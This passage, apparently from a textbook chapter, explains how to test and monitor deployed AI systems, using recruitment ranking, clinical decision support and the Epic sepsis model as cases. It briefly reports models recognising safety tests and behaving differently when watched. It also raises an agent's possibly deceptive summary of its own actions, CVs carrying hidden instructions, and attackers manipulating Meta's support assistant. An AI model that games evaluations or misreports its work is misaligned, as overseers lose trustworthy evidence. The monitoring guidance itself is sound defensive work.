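In a live pilot, people act on the system's outputs in a limited part of real work. Amsterdam ran one with Smart Check, an algorithm meant to help detect welfare fraud. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the algorithm was trained on historical data and used 15 data points to identify social assistance applications that might need further investigation. An employee then checked those applications. The city had analysed the algorithm for bias on characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality.

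Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw later investigated the project. A summary by the Rainforest Journalism Fund says that the city found bias in early tests and revised the algorithm, but that some biases remained in the live pilot, including one against women. The city then abandoned the system. The Pulitzer Center, which also published the journalists' account, reports that the system was neither fair nor effective in the pilot, although the city had followed emerging best practice and invested a lot of time and money.

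Fairness results can change between testing and live use for several reasons. New applicants may differ from those in the historical data. That data may also reflect whom caseworkers chose to investigate, so a group they rarely investigated can look more honest than it was. A correction that evens out errors between two groups can also increase them for a third. The published summaries don't show which of these, if any, affected Smart Check.

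Amsterdam's pilot was useful as a test because the city learned that the system had failed before adopting it more widely. But real applicants bore the risk during the pilot, and an unnecessary fraud investigation can be distressing even if it finds nothing. A pilot without a comparison group also can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes, such as a new team of caseworkers.

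### Randomised trials in live work

A randomised trial provides that comparison. Researchers assign people at random to work with or without the system, then compare the results. With enough people, the groups should be similar in other respects, so a clear difference in results probably comes from the system. Two such comparisons of Penda's AI Consult produced rather different results.

In the earlier study, Korom and colleagues used Penda's rollout of AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians from January to April 2025. The two groups handled 39,579 visits in total, though the abstract gives 39,849. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

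In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The physicians had judged care from written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write better ones, so some of the apparent reduction in errors may have been an improvement in the notes rather than in the care.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured what happened to patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool, and between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 of those clinicians' patients at 16 Penda clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

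Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. The two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower in the AI group (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the results are compatible with a useful reduction in treatment failures or a slight increase.

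Clinicians with AI Consult wrote better notes. In 2,000 reviewed visits, their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times those of clinicians without it. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in about 4%. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases. No serious harm linked to the tool was found. The tool cost about four US cents per patient.

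These results make it hard to treat fewer errors in the notes as proof of healthier patients. They don't show that AI Consult is useless, though. Most patients in both groups recovered, which left little room for improvement, and some control clinicians may already have learned from earlier versions of the tool. A rough formula shows how large a trial has to be to detect a change in a rare outcome:

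n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *n* is the number of patients in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would require about 10,800 patients in each group, more than twice as many as in this trial. The number would be higher still because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

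Few employers could run a trial on that scale, but they can measure a more frequent outcome. To test the ranking, an employer could randomly assign vacancies to recruiters working with or without the assistant, and have an independent reader check how many qualified applicants each shortlist missed. Missed applicants are probably much more common than treatment failures, so a smaller trial might be enough. It would still be too small to show much about a group with only a few applicants.

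Randomisation also fails if people don't stay in their groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people in a control group may use AI without permission. A recruiter assigned to work without the assistant could rank CVs with her own chatbot account, and the employer would then underestimate the ranking's benefit or harm. Agweyu and colleagues had to exclude 306 patients whom clinicians from both groups had seen.

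### Short trials and changing models

Most trials are too short to show how people's habits develop. Agweyu and colleagues followed each patient for two weeks, and the whole trial lasted less than three months. During the earlier Penda study, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, perhaps because they learned to avoid the problems it flagged. Over several years, the same clinicians might keep improving or come to depend on the tool. A recruiter who checks the ranking carefully during a two-week test may stop after six months without seeing an obvious mistake.

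The model may also change before a long trial ends. Korom and colleagues tested a tool built on GPT-4o, and stronger models were available by the time they published. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to keep the same model version throughout a trial and to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration rather than about AI in general.

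That advice makes a trial easier to interpret, but the provider may withdraw the tested version before the results arrive. The employer can then use replay to check whether the new model ranks applicants differently. If it does, the employer may need to repeat the field test, because recruiters may respond differently to new explanations or a more confident tone. How recruiters behave under time pressure probably changes more slowly than the model, so some findings will still apply after the tested version is withdrawn.

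### The ethics of live testing

The people most exposed to a live test often didn't agree to use the system. Recruiters may volunteer to try a system that ranks job applicants, but the applicants bear the consequences. Someone applying for welfare can't easily avoid a city's test by applying in another city.

Penda's two studies had ethical approval, and the clinicians kept control of every decision. Korom and colleagues included only patients who had signed the clinics' general consent form, which covered research use of their data. An ethics committee judged further consent unnecessary because the research didn't change the care patients would have received during the rollout. In the later trial, researchers asked patients for consent, and 322 of those eligible declined.

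Silent trials avoid most of these risks, but if the system flags a dangerous prescription, the researchers may know about it while the clinician doesn't. The researchers should decide before the trial who will look at such warnings, how quickly, and when to intervene. Intervening weakens the comparison slightly, but protecting a patient matters more.

The employer can reduce the risk to applicants by testing the system on old CVs, then running a silent trial, and using the ranking in live work only if both go well. During a pilot, someone should still read every CV. The employer should set a limit in advance, such as a number of missed candidates, at which it will stop the pilot. Recruiters in the example already rank people with an untested system, and letting them continue without measuring the results is worse for applicants than a careful trial, though some managers may think it wrong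 to experiment on applicants at all.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell when someone is testing them. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI is finding this ability more often in its newer models. A model that recognises a test may give the answers evaluators want and act differently in daily use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reports a related trend in which several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening.

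A model's ability to recognise a test matters most when assessors look for deliberate misbehaviour, such as an agent exceeding its permissions. It probably matters less for ordinary ranking errors, since a model that can't judge a CV well won't necessarily do better when it recognises a test. But it could affect a test of discrimination. If an employer submits pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, a model might recognise this familiar design and treat both CVs equally, then treat real applicants less fairly.

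Tests based on real work give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. In a silent trial, it receives the same requests as in normal use, and replayed requests at least contain real wording and real mistakes. But inconsistencies in the data or replies of simulated tools can reveal the test. In an imitation recruitment mailbox, for example, every applicant might have written on the same day, or nobody might ever answer the agent's reminders.

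## Monitoring a system in operation

The employer learns from a test how well the assistant ranked one set of applicants and what one group of recruiters did with the ranking. Both can change after the test. Engineers use "drift" to mean a change over time in a system's inputs, outputs or accuracy.

Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of a system after it is at least partly in operation. Suppose the ranking did well in its trials and the employer now allows it for about twenty vacancies a month. The employer needs to notice when the trial results stop applying, preferably before many applicants have lost a chance at a job.

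### Six things to monitor

There are few agreed methods for monitoring an AI system in operation. Rao and colleagues tried to organise the field in NIST AI 800-4, their March 2026 report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments into six categories of monitoring and applied the same categories to the papers. The table applies the categories to the ranking.

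| Category | Question about the ranking | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the assistant still place qualified applicants high enough? | Share of sampled applicants whom it wrongly placed too low |
| Operations | Does it process every application? | CVs that fail to load or are missing from the list |
| Human factors | What do recruiters do with the list? | Number of CVs they open, and how often they depart from the ranking |
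| Security | Can an applicant manipulate the result? | CVs that contain hidden instructions to the model |
| Compliance | Do recruiters keep to the law and the employer's rules? | Rankings for posts outside the approved list |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the practice shut out a group of people? | Shortlisting rates by group over a year |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected them. For the ranking, human factors matter at least as much as the model, because the assistant's mistakes keep more people from getting an interview if recruiters read less of each list.

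The main gaps are basic. Participants said they lacked trusted standards, often didn't know what to measure, and had few reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. They also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data is easy to find. For example, an employer could track response times and learn nothing about misplaced applicants. The report catalogues expert opinion, so it can't show how common or serious each problem is.

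### What to log

For each ranking, the employer needs the date, the vacancy, the prompt, the model version, the CVs submitted and the order in which the system ranked them. It also needs to know how many CVs the recruiter opened and whom she invited. Without the model version, nobody could later tell whether a rise in errors began with an update.

These records are usually kept in different places. The assistant's log contains the ranking, the applicant database shows which CVs the recruiter opened, and the interviews are in a calendar. Rao and colleagues list scattered logs among the barriers to monitoring. The employer can avoid much of this problem by giving every application a case number that all three systems store.

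Monitoring an agent also requires a record that the agent doesn't write. For the recruitment mailbox, the employer should get the list of sent messages from the mail server rather than rely on the agent's summary, which might be incomplete or even deceptive.

This monitoring creates a detailed record of applicants and staff. Removing names may not protect them, because someone could still identify a person from the times and details of their activity. The employer can reduce the risk by counting opened CVs per vacancy instead of per recruiter, letting only the reviewers see the text of applications, and deleting that text on a fixed date. But with a count per vacancy, the employer may not notice that one recruiter has stopped reading CVs.

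Checking for discrimination is especially awkward because the employer needs to know applicants' sex to compare shortlisting rates for men and women, but wouldn't want recruiters to have that information when they choose. It could collect the information on a voluntary form and store the answers separately, though applicants who decline to answer may differ from those who answer.

### Changes in the mix of uses

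The employer can also monitor what people ask the assistant to do. Once it has sorted the logged requests by task, as in the log analysis described earlier, it can compare two months with the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = sum of (p − q) × ln(p ÷ q)

For each task, p is its share of requests in the earlier month, q is its share in the later month, and ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. These figures are illustrative:

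| Task | Earlier month | Later month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 90% | 60% | 0.12 |
| Summarising | 9% | 15% | 0.03 |
| Ranking | 1% | 25% | 0.77 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.92 |

Ranking contributes by far the most, even though drafting's share changed by more percentage points. The formula weights proportional change heavily, and ranking's share grew 25-fold.

Analysts commonly treat a PSI above 0.25 as an alarm, but this threshold is a convention, and the formula doesn't show that it is right for a particular system. If ranking rises from 1% to 5% of requests while drafting falls from 90% to 86%, the PSI is only about 0.07. But if staff make 2,000 requests a month, recruiters' monthly ranking requests have risen from 20 to 100.

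Small samples can cause the opposite problem. If the employer sorted requests into ten tasks and compared two months of 50 requests each, chance alone would produce an average PSI of roughly 0.36. The PSI also can't be calculated when a task's earlier share was zero, as it is for any new use.

The employer should therefore set a separate limit for each high-risk use, such as thirty rankings a month, and look into the first request of any unapproved kind. The PSI is better for detecting gradual shifts among ordinary tasks that nobody would think to count separately.

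### Sampling cases and judging them

To estimate how often the ranking goes wrong, someone has to read CVs. Suppose that 5,000 applicants a month fall below the point where recruiters stop reading. The employer draws 300 of them at random, and an experienced recruiter finds nobody among them who should have been considered. By the 3 ÷ n rule of thumb, where n is the sample size, the true error rate could still be about 1%, or 50 people a month.

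A sample of 300 with no errors is weaker evidence than it sounds. In the worked rating, misplacing forty qualified people a month was enough to make the ranking high risk. An assistant with the same error rate would produce an error-free sample of 300 about one month in eleven.

The reader should come from outside the team that made the shortlist and shouldn't see where the assistant placed each CV. Another reader might still disagree with her. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues write that two physicians' ratings commonly diverge by 30–40% or more on the same task. If recruiters disagreed that much about who is qualified, the measured error rate could double just because a different person read the CVs.

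One remedy is to define a serious error more narrowly, for example as ranking an applicant too low when they meet every requirement in the advert. A second person can then check every CV that the first reader marks as an error, along with some that she doesn't. The counts will be more consistent, but they will leave out cases where the system ranks a promising applicant too low because they lack one formal qualification.

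Reading 300 CVs a month at five minutes each takes 25 hours. The employer should subtract those hours from the time it thinks the ranking saves. A small employer may find that the ranking saves no time overall, and that its recruiters could read the applications themselves instead.

### Telling a real rise from chance

Suppose instead that the trials found serious errors in 2% of these applicants, and the employer wants to know if the rate doubles to 4%. By the earlier formula for trial size, the employer needs about 1,140 labelled cases in each period, or 95 hours of reading, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If the 2% comes from an earlier test so large that the employer can treat the rate as known, about 480 new cases are enough.

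Repeating the test brings another difficulty. When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level still raises a false alarm one time in twenty. Over twelve independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

An employer that tracked ten measures this way would get about six false alarms a year, and its staff would probably start to ignore them.

Sequential tests solve this by controlling the false alarm rate for the whole series. The simplest method divides the 5% among the twelve months, so each result has to be significant at about the 0.4% level. More efficient methods use all the data collected so far, and some keep the overall rate at 5% however often anyone checks the results. But a real change then has to be larger or last longer to trigger an alarm.

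A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is good at detecting small rises that persist. Each month the employer adds the errors it found to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance, but never lets the total fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + errors − allowance)

In a monthly sample of 300, the employer expects 6 errors if the rate is 2% and 12 if it is 4%. It could set the allowance halfway between, at 9, and raise an alarm when the running total of errors above the allowance exceeds 6. If four samples contain 10, 11, 11 and 11 errors, the total rises from 1 to 3, 5 and then 7, and the alarm comes in the fourth month. Any one of these samples could easily have been bad luck, since even at a 2% rate a sample would contain 11 or more errors about once every two years.

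With these settings, the probability of a false alarm in a year is below 2% if the rate stays at 2%. If the rate doubles, the alarm takes about three months on average. By then, about 300 more qualified people than expected will have missed their chance, so a CUSUM doesn't replace a quick check after every model update.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals need tests with known error rates like these, because current monitoring is often manual, sporadic and reactive. This position paper covers predictive models, such as those that score a patient's risk, not generative systems, but much of its reasoning also applies to a ranking.

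Data can change in several ways. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, for instance because more job applicants come from other industries. In a label shift, the share of qualified applicants changes, perhaps because a competitor has closed and its staff are looking for work. In concept drift, the same input comes to mean something different, as when a warehouse automates and a forklift licence no longer makes someone suitable.

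The employer can look for a covariate shift by comparing this month's CVs with earlier ones, without labelling any cases. This comparison won't reveal concept drift or an update that makes the assistant worse at ranking the same sort of CVs, so the employer has to keep reading a random sample even when the applications look the same.

To test performance itself, Dolin and colleagues propose checking whether it has dropped by more than a margin, τ, that the organisation chooses in advance:

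M₀ − M₁ > τ

M₀ is the system's performance before deployment and M₁ is its performance now. Without a margin, an organisation with enough data would eventually get alarms about drops too small to matter. The fixed starting point helps detect gradual decline. An employer that compared each month only with the previous one might accept a fall of half a percentage point twelve times and finish the year six points down.

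An average can hide a serious problem for a small group. If people with career gaps make up a tenth of these applicants and their error rate rises from 2% to 8%, the overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.6%. A random sample of 300 would include about thirty of them, too few to show the change reliably. The employer can sample more people from a group it is worried about, but it may not think to check the group that is affected. Dolin and colleagues regard finding the worst-affected groups as an open problem.

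To monitor fairness, the employer also has to decide which definition of fairness to use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending in the US criminal justice system. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS discriminated against Black defendants because it wrongly rated more of them as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same risk in each group. Both sides used the same data but different definitions of fairness. An employer that chooses its definition after seeing the results can probably find one that the ranking satisfies.

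### AI judges as monitors

People read slowly, so the employer might use an AI judge, a model that scores another system's outputs against written instructions. It could read all 5,000 CVs below the cut-off each month and flag the applicants who look qualified.

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues warn that such judges have biases, including a preference for longer answers and for their own output. The researchers recommend using a judge from a different model family if possible. A judge built on the same model as the assistant might overlook the same applicants the assistant does, and the employer could then mistake their agreement for accuracy.

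People therefore have to check the judge on cases they have labelled themselves. Its sensitivity is the share of real errors that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct placements that it leaves unflagged. With both figures, the employer can correct the flag rate:

true error rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 6% of applicants, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%:

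(0.06 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 3.9%

Among 1,000 applicants, this means the assistant places 39 incorrectly, and the judge flags 31 of them. The judge also flags 29 applicants whom the assistant placed correctly, so nearly half of its flags are false.

The corrected error rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. The same flag rate would imply an error rate of 2.6% if the specificity were 96%, and 5.1% if it were 98%. People would have to label about 1,100 correctly placed applicants to measure the specificity to within one percentage point, and repeat the work if the judge changed or the applications became very different. The judge therefore saves less labour than it first appears to.

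The judge may be more valuable for choosing which CVs people should read. In the example, it would flag 300 of the 5,000 applicants. A recruiter who read those CVs would find about 156 qualified people, whereas a random 300 would contain about 12. But she couldn't estimate the error rate from the flagged CVs alone, and she would never learn which qualified applicants the judge missed. The employer therefore also needs to keep a random sample. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues describe a similar division of labour in health care, where automated checks clear low-risk outputs and send doubtful ones to clinicians.

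### Late, missing and altered outcomes

Outcomes analysis compares a system's outputs with what later happened, such as whether a new employee passed probation. A recruiter's opinion of a CV, by contrast, is only a prediction of how someone would do in the job. Outcomes can take months to arrive. If an assistant ranks applicants in January and the person hired starts a six-month probation in April, the result isn't known until October, and the provider may have changed the model several times by then.

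An organisation can sometimes use an earlier sign instead of waiting for a later outcome. A hospital, for example, can use whether a patient returns within 30 days as a substitute for whether they return within 90. Dolin and colleagues caution that such substitutes add noise and can become less reliable over time.

In recruitment, invitations to interview come within days, but they are a poor substitute measure of the assistant's accuracy because the recruiter chose whom to invite from its ranking. The more closely she followed the ranking, the more accurate the assistant would seem.

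A system can also look worse because people use it well. Suppose a hospital's model warns that a patient will deteriorate, a nurse acts on the warning, and the patient recovers. In the records, this looks like a false alarm. Retraining the model on those records might teach it to stop warning about similar patients.

The employer can learn more about the applicants it would normally reject by interviewing a few chosen at random from below the cut-off, without telling the interviewers where the assistant ranked each applicant. If these applicants do about as well as those from the top of the list, the ranking adds little. The interviews take time, and a few won't provide much evidence, but the employer can combine the results over a year.

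People may also adapt to the system. Once applicants learn that software ranks their CVs, they may copy phrases from the job advert. The software may then be less able to distinguish applicants who can do the job from those whose CVs merely match the advert. Using the software to rank applicants would then be partly responsible for the fall in its accuracy.

### Who acts on an alarm

Participants in the NIST workshops said it was often unclear what should happen after monitoring found an anomaly, and asked who could act on it. They also asked how often to monitor, and whether to do so on a fixed schedule or in response to particular events. Rao and colleagues list these as open questions.

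Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues suggest that in health care the developer should track drift and system stability, while the organisation using the product should check the safety of its own workflow. The same split makes sense for the writing assistant, because only the employer can see how far down the list its recruiters read.

The employer could count rankings every week, review 300 CVs every month and replay past vacancies whenever the model changes. The person outside recruitment who challenges the employer's risk ratings could also receive the alarms, since that person can already stop the ranking.

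The employer should also decide in advance what happens immediately after each kind of alarm. If the CUSUM total passes its limit, recruiters could read every CV until someone has investigated the cause. Passing a lower warning level might lead only to a larger sample the following month. Without such rules, it is easy to dismiss an inconvenient alarm as chance, and sometimes that will be correct.

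### How many hospitals monitor their AI

Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of the AI-based health tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment. The figure comes from a review of 692 devices that the agency authorised between 1995 and 2023. The reviewers counted public approval summaries that contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance, which is slightly different from a surveillance plan, and found 62. A manufacturer might monitor its device without mentioning this in the summary, so the true share could be higher.

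Surveys of US hospitals give much higher figures for local evaluation, meaning that a hospital checks a model on its own patients' data. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report what hospitals that used predictive AI said in 2024:

| Practice | For at least some models | For most or all models |
|---|---|---|
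| Evaluating accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Evaluating bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluating or monitoring after deployment | 79% | 58% |

The share of hospitals reported as checking their models for bias depends heavily on whether it includes those that checked only some of them. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025) describes an analysis of the 2023 survey by Paige Nong and colleagues, in which 61% of the hospitals using predictive models evaluated them for accuracy and only 44% for bias. In Chang and colleagues' data for the same year, 44% checked most or all of their models for bias, and another 29% checked some or a few.

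*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the 2024 survey but also counted hospitals whose models were not built into their patient record systems. Of all the hospitals counted, 53% monitored most or all of their predictive models after deployment. About a third did not evaluate accuracy, evaluate bias or monitor after deployment for most of their models.

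Hospitals reported these practices themselves, and only about half of those invited responded to the 2024 survey. One person usually answered for the whole hospital, and 18% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital monitored its models after deployment. A hospital that answered yes could be doing anything from running a monthly statistical test to occasionally looking at a dashboard.

Nong and colleagues found that better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to evaluate them. Hospitals with less money often buy models designed for patients who may be very different from their own, so they may need local evaluation more but be less able to do it.

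The evaluation figures also cover only predictive AI, not generative AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than twice the share a year earlier. The most common use was writing clinical notes from recordings of consultations. A hospital can compare a risk score with what later happened to the patient, but to check a note, someone has to compare it with what the doctor and patient said.

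## Investigating incidents and reviewing a deployment

An employer that monitors the ranking may learn that errors have increased, but someone still has to decide whether recruiters should keep using it. That decision belongs in a review, which the employer holds after an incident or a statistical alarm, or on a date it set when it approved the use.

### Comparing the approval with present use

Suppose the employer approved the ranking for about twenty vacancies a month, on condition that recruiters read the top thirty CVs on every list. Six months later, a reviewer looks for records that show whether each assumption in the approval documents held.

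She checks how people use the assistant first, because the other comparisons mean little if they now use it for something else. She finds in the logs that two recruiters have begun to ask it which of last year's rejected candidates to call back. Those candidates wrote their CVs for other posts, and some have since changed jobs, so the trial results are poor evidence of how well the assistant ranks them.

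She then compares the number of serious errors with the trial, which found them in 2% of applicants below the cut-off. At that rate, the 1,800 CVs sampled over six months (300 a month) should contain about 36 serious errors, but the readers found 54. If the true rate were still 2%, chance would produce at least that many in less than one in two hundred reviews. The monthly alarm allows nine errors a month, and 54 errors over six months average exactly nine, so it might never have gone off.

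The kinds of error matter as well as the total. If 15 of the 54 errors involve two-column CVs, which the assistant reads in the wrong order, the employer can fix that fault and should reread the CVs of applicants who used that layout.

Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), so many reviewers have no full list of predicted failures to compare incidents with. They can at least record what has gone wrong so far, for use in the next review.

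The reviewer should check safeguards in the same way. The approval relied on recruiters reading thirty CVs, but the applicant database shows that they typically open eleven. A safeguard that has caught nothing is harder to judge, because there may have been nothing to catch or nobody may have been checking. The employer can find out which by repeating the test that moves strong candidates to the bottom of a practice ranking, to see whether recruiters notice them. The reviewer should also confirm that the person with authority to stop the ranking still works there.

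Next the reviewer hears from the people affected. Few applicants will have complained, so she can write to a random sample of those rejected, explain how the employer used the assistant, and offer each a second reading of their CV. An applicant may know something missing from the employer's records, such as that her CV had a second page. Some will blame the ranking for a correct rejection, so the reviewer has to check their accounts against the CVs. Recruiters may explain that they open only eleven CVs because nobody can read thirty in the time allowed.

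The employer then chooses among four outcomes, which it can combine.

| Decision | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Use, errors and safeguards are close to what the employer approved | Keep the ranking and set the next review date |
| Restrict | The problem affects only some posts, users or applicants | Have a recruiter read every two-column CV |
| Retest | The use or the model has changed too much for the old results to apply | Try the call-back ranking on old applications |
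| Withdraw | The harm is serious and no available safeguard reliably prevents it | Return to reading all the CVs |

Here the employer would probably restrict the original ranking and retest the call-backs. It should stop the call-backs during the retest, because continuing them would amount to approving them. Approvals should also expire unless someone renews them, because otherwise postponing a review has the same effect as deciding to continue.

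Withdrawing the system needs some planning, because recruiters may switch to personal accounts. Withdrawal also doesn't help applicants the system has already ranked wrongly. The employer can reread the CVs for posts that are still open, and invite applicants who were wrongly passed over for filled posts to apply for the next suitable one.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

A sepsis model used in US hospitals is a well-known example of a large gap between reported and observed performance. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic patient records, sells the model, which repeatedly calculates a sepsis score from a patient's record. Each hospital chooses the score at which the software alerts staff. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds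 of US hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had published much about its accuracy.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the sepsis model on records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The study left out stays in which the model's alerts could reach staff, because early treatment after an alert might have changed the outcome.

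The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the AUC in Michigan was 0.63.

The researchers also looked at what would happen if the software raised an alert at a score of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended. The published totals give these counts:

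| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the stays with sepsis, and 88% of its alerts were false. Even with only one alert per patient, staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had also recognised many of the cases themselves. The model flagged a patient who had not received antibiotics in good time in only 183 of the 2,552 stays. That last figure may be the most useful to a hospital deciding whether to keep the alerts, because it comes closest to showing what the model adds to ordinary care.

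Epic disputed the findings. It said that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital does before use, and that their threshold suited a team that wanted to flag many patients. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model, which already missed 67% of cases, would have missed more. Changing the threshold would not have changed the AUC, though retraining the model on local patients might have improved it. Epic's development work and the Michigan study also defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the gap in performance.

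Later research suggests that the result was not unique to Michigan, though the model's performance varies. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) found AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in one network. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found that the model did little better than chance when judged only on scores from before clinicians had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. Some of its apparent performance probably came from records of what clinicians had already ordered.

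A weak model can still be useful in a good workflow. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial in one emergency department, in which the model's alerts went to both doctors and pharmacists. Patients in the alert group typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. The trial had about 600 patients, so it is better evidence about speed than about survival.

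In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. All four studies examined the original version, so a hospital using the new version can't assume that the poor results or the good one still apply.

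### Finding the cause of an incident

A review covers the whole deployment, but an incident inquiry starts from one case. Suppose the woman in 140th place learns that software ranked her and complains. The assistant may well have made a mistake, but the employer needs to know what to change. It should first save all its records of that ranking. The inquiry can then look for four kinds of cause:

- **Model error.** Two people read her CV without knowing her rank, and both consider her qualified. The employer then repeats the stored request twenty times. If she always comes between 130th and 150th, the assistant consistently undervalues her CV. If she comes anywhere from 5th to 250th, the ranking is too unstable to use.
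- **Wrong use.** The employer compares the request with the approval. If it had approved the assistant only for adverts, nobody had tested whether it could rank applicants at all.
- **Weak workflow.** The assistant may have done its part correctly with bad material, for instance because the second page of her CV failed to upload or the recruiter pasted in an old advert.
- **Missing oversight.** Someone was supposed to read a sample of low-ranked CVs each month, but had stopped doing so, and no one noticed.

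For each cause, the investigator asks whether the applicant would have had a fair reading if only that cause had been different. The answer may be yes for several causes. If the employer then fixes only the upload fault, the application of the next good applicant whom the assistant misplaces will still go unread.

The recruiter could have read further down the list, but if all her colleagues stop at the same point, the employer won't achieve much by correcting only her. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. They can limit this effect by mixing the disputed CV with twenty others before asking anyone to judge it.

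An incident in April 2026 shows how the causes can overlap. Hackers took over Instagram accounts by persuading Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to new email addresses. The hackers misused the assistant, but investigators would also have to ask why it complied and why it could change an address without a separate identity check. Blocking the wording the hackers used would not fix the missing identity check.

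The last step is to search for similar cases. If a missing page caused the complaint, the employer can look for every CV that lost a page, including those of applicants who never complained.

### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes parts of this work compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend the use. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

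Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That minimum is short for recruitment, because an employer that deletes January's logs in July will no longer have the ranking of candidates in October, when it learns whether the new employee passed probation.

Under Article 72, providers must follow a monitoring plan to systematically collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime. Deployers may provide some of the data. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the Commission to publish guidance on these plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

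Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

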